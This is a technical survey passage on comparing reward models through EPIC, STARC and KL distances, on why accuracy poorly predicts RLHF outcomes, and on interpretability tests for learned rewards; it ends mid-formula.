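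Gleave and colleagues' argument uses an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same expected return and regret is always zero, however much the reward functions differ. A distance that ignores the environment has to give the same positive number here as in an environment where the difference matters. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the transition probabilities first, so in the random environment it turns both rewards into zero and the distance between them is zero.

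The claim that there is no upper bound is the more serious criticism, because Gleave and colleagues did prove one. Skalse and colleagues even extend it to pairs of policies that are not optimal. They object to the bound's factor of $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, which can be huge even when the agent has little influence over its reward.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner receives 1,000 points when it is sunny and −1,000 when it rains, plus 1 point on its dock and −1 on the floor. A learned reward gives the same points for weather but reverses those for the dock and the floor. If all four combinations of weather and location are equally common, the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and their EPIC distance is 0.001. But the robot can't change the weather, so if it is trained on the learned reward, it stays on the floor and earns the lowest original reward it can.

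EPIC's bound still holds in this case, because the reward's size of about 1,000 cancels the distance of 0.001. EPIC's bound limits the loss relative to the size of the reward, most of which comes from the weather, while STARC's limits it relative to what the robot can affect. STARC averages out the weather and treats the two rewards as exact opposites. Its bound seems more useful when the environment is known, since a user cares about how much of the achievable reward the robot gets. When the environment isn't known in advance, EPIC's bound at least remains valid, subject to coverage. Skalse and colleagues also describe environment-independent relatives of STARC, with weaker guarantees.

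### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the difference between rewards in small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They generated 49,152 pairs of random reward functions and computed how well each measure correlated with regret. They counted only the regret of optimal policies, so the results don't show how well the measures track the worst case that the theorems describe.

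| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, Euclidean norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 tested combinations of scaling and distance, and eight of the ten best measures used VAL. The choice of norm also mattered. One combination that used EPIC's canonicalisation but measured size and distance by the largest entry had a correlation of only 0.052.

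In a straight-line fit, STARC explains 73% of the variation in regret (correlation 0.856), while EPIC explains 61% (correlation 0.778). STARC is clearly better in these environments, but it leaves 27% of the variation unexplained even though every quantity can be computed exactly. Random reward functions may also differ from each other in different ways than trained reward models do.

### Low error, high regret

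The distance between the learned and true rewards can be close to zero on the training data even if optimizing the learned reward produces a policy with high regret. For example, a prompt might have many ordinary responses with a true reward of 0.9, which the learned model scores correctly, and one harmful response with a true reward of 0, which the model scores 1. If the harmful response makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.001, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response has a regret of 0.9.

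Better coverage would have prevented this. A policy that follows the learned scores goes wrong only if the model overrates the policy's choice or underrates the best response, and these two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. If every response makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\text{average error}}{p}.$$

If every response had a share of at least 1%, an average error of 0.001 would limit the regret to 0.1. But a language model can write so many different responses that most of them have a share close to zero, which makes the limit too high to be useful.

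Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this problem an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret when the data distribution covers all possible inputs. But how low the error must be depends on the distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there are distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and still permits a policy with high regret.

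They also find that regularising the policy, as RLHF does, leaves similar problems. For example, if the reference policy writes the harmful response 0.1% of the time, as in the data, a strong penalty keeps it rare because its learned score is only 0.1 above the others. At temperature 0.1, the trained policy writes it 0.27% of the time. Weakening the penalty raises this to 13% at temperature 0.02 and 96% at 0.01. Making the response a thousand times rarer in the data and the reference policy would cut its contribution to the average error a thousandfold, but the KL divergence from the reference policy to one that always writes it would rise by only $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats.

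Two papers from 2026 derive bounds with the same structure for KL-regularised training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between a policy's apparent and true performance. The KL penalty is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves only the reward model's error. The bound combines that error on the training data with a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from the data. The penalty can help only indirectly, by limiting how far the policy moves.

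*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in terms of the variance of the reward error and a coverage factor. Bounded rewards keep the variance bounded, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore focuses on collecting labels from a distribution that keeps this factor small. That distribution includes responses intermediate between those of the policy trained on the learned reward and those of the ideal policy.

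Tran and colleagues measured a similar effect in a simulated recommender system. They inferred users' rewards from behaviour, then changed the environment by suppressing each user's favourite genre, which pushed the new policies into states absent from that user's data. For two existing methods, every additional 10% of time in such states lowered the normalised return by about 17 percentage points. Their own method, which fills the gaps with data from other users, showed no significant decline.

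### From weak measures to strong ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rank measures of reward error from weakest to strongest. The weakest is best-response distance, the reward lost by taking the action that the learned model scores highest. The KL divergence between the softmax policies of the learned and true rewards is stronger. The strongest measures are norms, such as the largest gap between the two rewards on any action.

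If two reward models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every option, the KL between their policies at temperature $\tau$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\tau^2)$, so small reward differences imply a small KL. A small KL does not imply small reward differences, even if both sets of rewards have the same average. At temperature 1, the rewards (5, −5) and (10, −10) differ by 5 on both options, but the KL is only 0.0004 nats because both policies almost always choose the first. A small KL does guarantee similar action probabilities. To bound the reward difference from these, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to divide by the smallest probability that either policy gives any action, which makes the bound very loose when some actions are rare.

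The KL in turn limits best-response distance. For $m$ actions, their proof shows that the loss from the learned model's favourite action is at most

$$\tau \ln\frac{1+m\delta}{1-m\delta}, \qquad \delta = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

provided that $m\delta$ is below 1. The loss shrinks only with the square root of the KL. In the example of the two near-tied options at temperature 1, the KL is 0.00005 nats and the formula gives 0.02, while the actual loss is 0.01. The condition is also strict when there are many actions. With two actions the KL has to be below 0.5 nats, with ten below 0.02, and with a thousand below 0.000002. A small KL between language-model policies therefore guarantees little about their single best responses.

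Reward models that agree on the best action can still have a nonzero KL divergence, because rescaling the scores changes the KL but not the best action. Best-response distance is enough for someone who will always take the top action in the same environment, but too weak for someone who expects the options to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this as a reason for wanting the stronger measures.

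Identical behaviour likewise leaves the reward partly unknown. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much stays unknown for several kinds of policy. A softmax policy reveals more than an optimal one, because it shows how strongly the agent prefers each action. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the rewards compatible with a softmax policy $\pi^*$ are exactly those of the form

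$$R_f(s,a) = f(s) + \tau\ln\pi^*(a\mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\big],$$

for any function $f$ of the state. They differ from one another by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Rescaling is no longer free, because doubling the reward at the same temperature changes the policy. A KL of zero in every state is thus stronger evidence than a STARC distance of zero, which ignores scale. Both apply only to the environment in question.

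### Which inferences hold

All the rows about KL between policies assume that training reaches the exact optimum, with the same reference policy and temperature for both reward models.

| If this is true | does this follow? | Answer | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions are identical | Policies behave alike | No | The models may rank states in opposite orders |
| All reward gaps are small | KL between policies is small | Yes | Gaps must be small relative to the temperature, and the horizon short |
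| KL between policies is small | Rewards are similar | No | Constants, shaping and rare actions can differ |
| KL from the optimal policy is small | Regret is low | Yes, and conversely | Averaged over the tested policy's states; regret includes the entropy bonus |
| KL between policies is small | Top actions are about equally good | Sometimes | KL must be well below $2/m^2$ for $m$ actions |
| Top actions are the same | KL between policies is small | No | The strength of preference may differ |
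| EPIC distance is small | Optimal policies have low regret | Sometimes | $K$ times the reward's size times the distance must be small |
| EPIC distance is large | Regret is high | No | The environment may make the difference irrelevant |
| STARC distance is small | No apparent improvement loses much | Yes | One finite environment; "small" depends on an unstated constant |
| STARC distance is large | Some apparent improvement loses a lot | Yes | One finite environment; it need not be the one that training makes |
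| Average error on the data is low | Regret is low | Sometimes | The data must cover whatever the policy may do |

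## What experiments on language-model reward models have found

Most formulas connecting rewards to policies describe the policy at the end of an idealised training run. Developers of language models stop training much earlier, often after a few passes through the prompts, so the resulting policy depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. Only experiments can show whether a measured difference between reward models predicts a difference between the language models trained on them. Most such experiments have measured the difference between reward models as accuracy on preference pairs rather than as a KL divergence, and accuracy has been a poor predictor.

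### Accuracy by itself

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies on reward models of varying accuracy. The policies were T5 language models, small by current standards, that wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The researchers trained separate reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness, and stopped their training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

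The result is weaker than it sounds, because the policies were scored by other reward models, whose accuracies of 77.8%, 69.6% and 70.9% were barely above those of the best reward models under test. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. They also noticed that, in two of the three tasks, the most successful reward models gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones.

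### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, presents a theory centred on reward variance. This is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts if there are several. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy for the same prompt.

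Suppose that a policy writes only two responses to a prompt, the better one with probability $p$, and that the reward model scores the better one higher by $g$. If $\theta$ is the difference between the policy's logits for the two responses, then

$$\text{reward variance} = p(1-p)\,g^2, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\,\text{expected score} = p(1-p)\,g.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a gap of 1, the variance and the slope are both 0.25. With a gap of 0.01, the variance is 0.000025 and the slope is 0.0025. The reward model ranks the two responses correctly in both cases, but training pushes the policy a hundred times more weakly in the second.

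If all the scores were that close together, multiplying them by 100 would solve the problem. The problem is harder to fix when the scores are well spread overall but close together on the responses the policy is likely to write. For example, a reward model might score gibberish several points below fluent answers, but score all fluent answers within a hundredth of a point of each other.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this limit ten times higher. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. For a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, they show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training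 with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it scores one good response far above all the others.

One experiment tested the theory by training policies, starting from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after some supervised training. A published reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth was made by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale before training.

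| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

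The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, one learned reward model worked better for training than the true reward.

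These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999 in the figures above. The experiment therefore shows that low variance can ruin an accurate reward model, but it can't show which of the two properties matters more among reward models trained in the usual way. Razin and colleagues say that the negative correlations with accuracy need not hold for other sets of reward models.

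Accuracy became more important as training continued. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

Reward variance depends on the policy too, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models, and which model raised the true reward most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most in the reward they were trained on, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise accordingly.

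Standardising the scores makes softmax KL easier to interpret, but it can hide a difference in variance between reward models. If the responses come from the policy, dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation gives every reward model the same variance. Two reward models can then have a KL near zero and still train the policy at different speeds, so it is worth reporting the original standard deviations as well.

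### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Two reward models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which mistakes matter for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and RLOO. In their simplest case, training changes the logit of a response $y$ at the rate

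$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average score. A common response with a fairly good score can therefore gain ground faster than a rare response with an excellent one.

In this example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy initially writes them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly scores the second response −1.

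| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with true reward | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 79% | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the best response's. The policy ends up producing the mediocre response almost every time, and then learns very slowly because it rarely samples anything else. With the error, only the best response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

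They classify other errors in the same way.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
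| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can speed up training |

An error in the score of a rare response may have little effect in a short training run but let that response dominate the policy in a long one. This reconciles the claim about rare responses with the formula for KL-regularised policies, under which a response that one policy writes once in a million times can dominate another policy. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the starting probability that counts as "rare enough" shrinks exponentially with training time. For a score error of 1 and response features of length 1, the two policies stay within 5 percentage points of each other up to time 1 if the starting probability is below about 5 in a million. For the same to hold up to time 2, the starting probability has to be below about 2 in 10 billion.

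Shang and colleagues then trained four language models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 public reward models. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a "harm-aware" version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with that gain, and some correlations were negative.

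The main results measure accuracy on the prompts that the policies trained on, where it should be most informative. Measuring it on *RewardBench 2* instead gave similar trends, so moving the test closer to the training prompts is not enough to make accuracy a good guide. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help either.

The same theory applies to rewards that come from a rule instead of a learned model. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, the model sometimes learned only that one with the half-point reward, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward.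 When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

### Best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning

Accuracy predicts performance much better when the policy is not trained. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to find the one correct response among four. The paper also tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Average scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average scores on those tests. The paper used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got too many of the 16 answers right for the choice to matter.

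They then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below are averages over different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
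| The same, with deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine matching reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, even though their benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points.

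Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the result after PPO, but this comes almost entirely from the three models with reversed labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, while the correlation with best-of-16 results is still 0.66. A benchmark score can thus identify a broken reward model, but among the working ones in this experiment, those with higher scores tended to give worse results after PPO.

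Part of the reason is that best-of-16 sampling uses only the ranking of answers the starting model writes, while PPO keeps changing the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling, but not always for reinforcement learning.

Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so different training after that point was enough to cause the mismatch. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. The developers recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model rather than downloading the finished reward model. The evidence for this comes from five mismatched reward models and one starting policy.

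### More accurate judges and worse writers

In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than verdict-only judges but usually trained worse policies. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and the policies between 0.6 and 8 billion. The policies learned by online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and an update makes the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked.

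A larger reference judge rated the policies on the Elo scale. Across eight matched comparisons, policies trained with verdict-only judges had peak ratings 126 points higher on average than those trained with reasoning judges, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. Resampling the matches left five of the eight gaps clearly above zero. Only the smallest policy had a higher peak rating when trained with the reasoning judge, and the difference was small.

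The judges in those comparisons also differed in training method, because the researchers trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges on labelled examples. Raychev and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment, where they took several checkpoints from the training of one reasoning judge and used each to train a policy. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%. The gap in accuracy is small, but the checkpoints shared the same architecture, data and training method.

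Larger judges did help. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at a score of 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The ranking of policies also depended on when training stopped. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by the last recorded step, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

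A high rating did not guarantee varied or original writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. The reference judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so its preferences may resemble those of the judges that did well. The follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, with the verdict-only side winning 42 of 80 comparisons.

### What reward models disagree about

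Accuracy doesn't show what two reward models disagree about, but comparing their scores can. Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten reward models score every token as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They compared only scores and trained no policies.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", and the Llama-based model to "freedom". They differed even more in what they scored lowest, which was slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that such words occur disproportionately in the rejected responses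 of the training data, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word is, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. Word frequency should be irrelevant to both, so the effect probably comes from the language models that the reward models were built on.

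Pairs of reward models with similar ranks on the RewardBench leaderboard also tended to order the tokens similarly. Similarity in rank and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation in how well the models' token rankings agreed. Benchmark scores therefore give some indication of which reward models resemble each other, although they are poor predictors of which will train the best policy.

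It is unclear how much of this disagreement would affect a policy. Each vocabulary has at least 128,000 tokens, and a policy would write very few of them in answer to this question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that the most probable first tokens of tuned language models were mostly words like "The" and "A". If Shang and colleagues' argument is right, a disagreement about a fragment of code that the policy never writes would have almost no effect in a short training run. A disagreement about "love" and "freedom" is more likely to affect the policy.

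### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues followed up the contrast between love and freedom with the same ten reward models. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency", which covers achievement and ability, and "communion", which covers relationships. The Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. When the question asked for the worst thing, the preferences reversed. The average differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

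The same contrast appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether preference training removes the gap, they trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Gemma and Llama models after that many pairs. Two public reward models from another team had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs,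 but that team used a training method designed to preserve features of the base model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues say that these biases lead to meaningful differences in the behaviour of language models. They infer this from the highest-scoring tokens and did not train any policies on the reward models. Elle's comparison of reward models with survey respondents has the same limitation. The inference is plausible because training favours high-scoring responses, but neither study measured the size of the effect on a finished chatbot.

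These findings also complicate the advice to match the reward model to the policy. A matched reward model worked better with PPO, but it would probably share the policy's inherited values. It would then reward the policy for values it already has, and a KL penalty would keep the policy close to its starting point.

### Reconstructing the reward that a policy has learned

A trained policy may also have learned something different from the reward used to train it. One way to check is to work backwards from the policy to the reward that it appears to optimise. For KL-regularised training, rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

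$$\tau \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \tau\ln Z_r(x).$$

The left side can be computed from the probabilities of the tuned model and its starting point alone. If training has reached the optimum, the left side equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose that the starting policy writes two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The optimal policy writes the better response 88% of the time. If training stops when the policy writes it 70% of the time, the reconstructed reward gap is $0.5\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42$ instead of 1. The reconstruction ranks the responses correctly but gives less than half the true gap, and the KL divergence from the actual policy to the optimal one is 0.12 nats.

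A reconstructed reward may also be unreliable on unfamiliar responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that reward models defined by a language model's probabilities generalise worse than those with a separate scoring layer, even when both use the same data, loss and language model.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried instead to find the learned reward in a model's internal activity. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Training Objectives*, called this learned reward the "implicit reward model" and aimed to measure its "divergence" from the reward model used in training, meaning the difference between predicted and actual rewards, not a KL divergence.

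Their main test used a reward simple enough to check by hand. Ten people had rated each word in a public list from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The reward for a film review was the sum of its words' average ratings, divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10. A word rated 3 thus added 0.6. Marks and colleagues trained language models on this reward with PPO and a KL penalty, and then reconstructed what they had learned in four steps:

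1. They picked the five layers whose weights had changed most during training.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a layer's activity using a small number of active features, on those layers.
3. They compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the features for "great" and "okay" counted as positive reward, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as negative reward.
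4. They trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict these signed distances from the features, after rescaling them to the range of the true reward. The difference between the probe's predictions and the true reward was their measure of divergence.

For example, if "precious" is positive in the word list but the probe predicts a negative reward for it, that counts as a divergence. The researchers also had GPT-4 describe the features and judge which were relevant to the task, then checked whether the probe relied on the same ones. They applied a version of the method to four models, with 70 million to 2 billion parameters, which they had tuned to be either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. Those models learned directly from preference pairs, so there was no separate reward model to compare with, and the probe only had to classify text as positive or negative.

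A match between the probe and the true reward is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers chose the plus and minus signs from the sentence labels, so only the sizes of the distances come from the model. An untuned language model also distinguishes "great" from "okay", so applying the same steps to it would show how much of the match comes from tuning. A large distance between two words shows only that the model represents them differently, and may not make the model more likely to write either one.

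## Testing whether two reward models produce different behaviour

The most direct way to test whether two reward models lead to different behaviour is to train policies on both and compare what the policies do. This also takes the most compute. Tests that need less compute can show what to look for, and sometimes they give a reason to drop the claim that behaviour will differ before training any policies.

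| Test | New training | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Read the states that contribute most | None | A guess about what the models disagree on |
| Saliency maps and edited inputs | None | Which inputs cause the disagreement |
| Best-of-$n$ picks | None | Different choices among responses that the starting policy already writes |
| Score a ranked series of policies | One series, shared by all reward models | A different order for familiar policies |
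| Train policies on each model | Several runs per model | Different behaviour under one training method |
| Repeat in a changed environment | Sometimes | Whether the difference depends on the environment |

### Reading states and tracing inputs

Looking at a few dozen of the states that contribute most to the divergence is usually enough to form a guess, such as "the new model favours longer answers". It is best to write the guess down before running the later tests, so that nobody fits it to the results. If no policy would reach nearly all of the states examined, the divergence is a weak reason to expect different behaviour.

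Saliency maps help check such a guess. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects a model's output, for example by computing how much the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied the technique to reward models. In one of their gridworlds, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The reward model received pictures from before and after each move. It needed the earlier picture to locate the goal, because the agent hides the block when standing on it. But the saliency map showed that the score depended almost entirely on the later picture.

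Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave a reward of 1 whenever it detected no goal block, and they tested this with edited images. When they deleted the goal, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had not reached it. When they added a second goal, the reward for reaching one of the two was close to 0.

They then trained policies in a version of the gridworld with two goals. The reward model's scores were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still had the highest score. But if the grid contained an object that erased the goals, an agent trained on this reward model would head for that object and earn nothing.

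A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect a reward model's output, but those parts may not affect the best policy. Two Atari games illustrate this. In Seaquest, the map showed that the reward model relied on the on-screen score display, and removing the display made the model's output much noisier. In Breakout, the model relied on the ball, and removing the score display made no difference to its output. The table gives the true returns of policies trained with and without the display.

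| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |

Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest policy did better without the display, although the maps alone suggested that removing it would hurt Seaquest most. The table gives one figure per condition and no error bars, so the improvement may be noise, but there is no sign of the expected damage.

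Potential shaping and rescaling also change a saliency map without changing the best policy. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore rewrote reward functions into simpler equivalent ones before plotting them, and found the results were often much easier to understand. To compare two reward models, one can put both on a common scale and make a saliency map of the difference between their scores. This map leaves out the inputs that both models treat alike.

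An input with a small gradient can also have a large effect on behaviour if it varies widely. In the Reacher task, where the trained arm spun instead of reaching its target, Tien and colleagues found only a slight positive gradient for the arm's speed. They discovered its importance by plotting the range of each input over the trained policy's run, where speed varied enormously. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per unit of speed adds 0.02 to the reward over a range of 2, but adds 2 over a range of 200. Multiplying each gradient by the range that a policy could plausibly reach is a better way to find the inputs that may be affecting its behaviour.

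### Comparing the best of n

Best-of-$n$ sampling turns each reward model into a simple policy without any training. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a fixed language model generated 8 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The researchers reused these responses for every reward model so that sampling luck could not favour any of them. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response to each prompt, and two larger reward models from other developers scored the picks.

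The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which the two reward models pick the same response. By chance, they would agree on one in eight prompts here. It is more useful to compare their agreement with that of two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, because those also disagree often. The share doesn't distinguish near-ties from serious disagreements, so it also helps to check how highly each model scores the other's picks.

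Eisenstein and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation. With their largest reward models on the summarisation task, a randomly chosen summary had an average score of 0.673. A model scored its own pick from 16 summaries at 2.449 on average, and the pick of a model from another pretraining run at 2.023. The other model's pick achieved $1.350/1.776 = 76\%$ of the possible gain. For models that shared a pretraining run, the figure was 89%.

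| Candidates | Gap in score, different pretraining | Share of gain, different pretraining | Share of gain, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 76% | 90% |
| 16 | 0.43 | 76% | 89% |
| 64 | 0.53 | 76% | 89% |

The gap grows with the number of candidates $n$, but the share of the gain stays the same, so the wider gap does not indicate growing disagreement. If two models' scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, this share equals the correlation between their scores for the same prompt, whatever the value of $n$. A share that fell as $n$ rose would be more worrying, because it would mean the models disagree most about the responses they score highest.

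If the two reward models pick different responses, they lead to different behaviour under best-of-8 sampling, a mild form of optimisation that moves a policy only about 1.2 nats from its starting point. Matching picks are weaker evidence that the reward models lead to the same behaviour, because reinforcement learning can reach responses that the starting model never writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also shows that success at best-of-$n$ need not carry over to reinforcement learning.

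### Scoring a ranked series of policies

For robots and games, recorded behaviour can play the part of the candidate responses. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's returns reproduce human preferences between trajectories. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula

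$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

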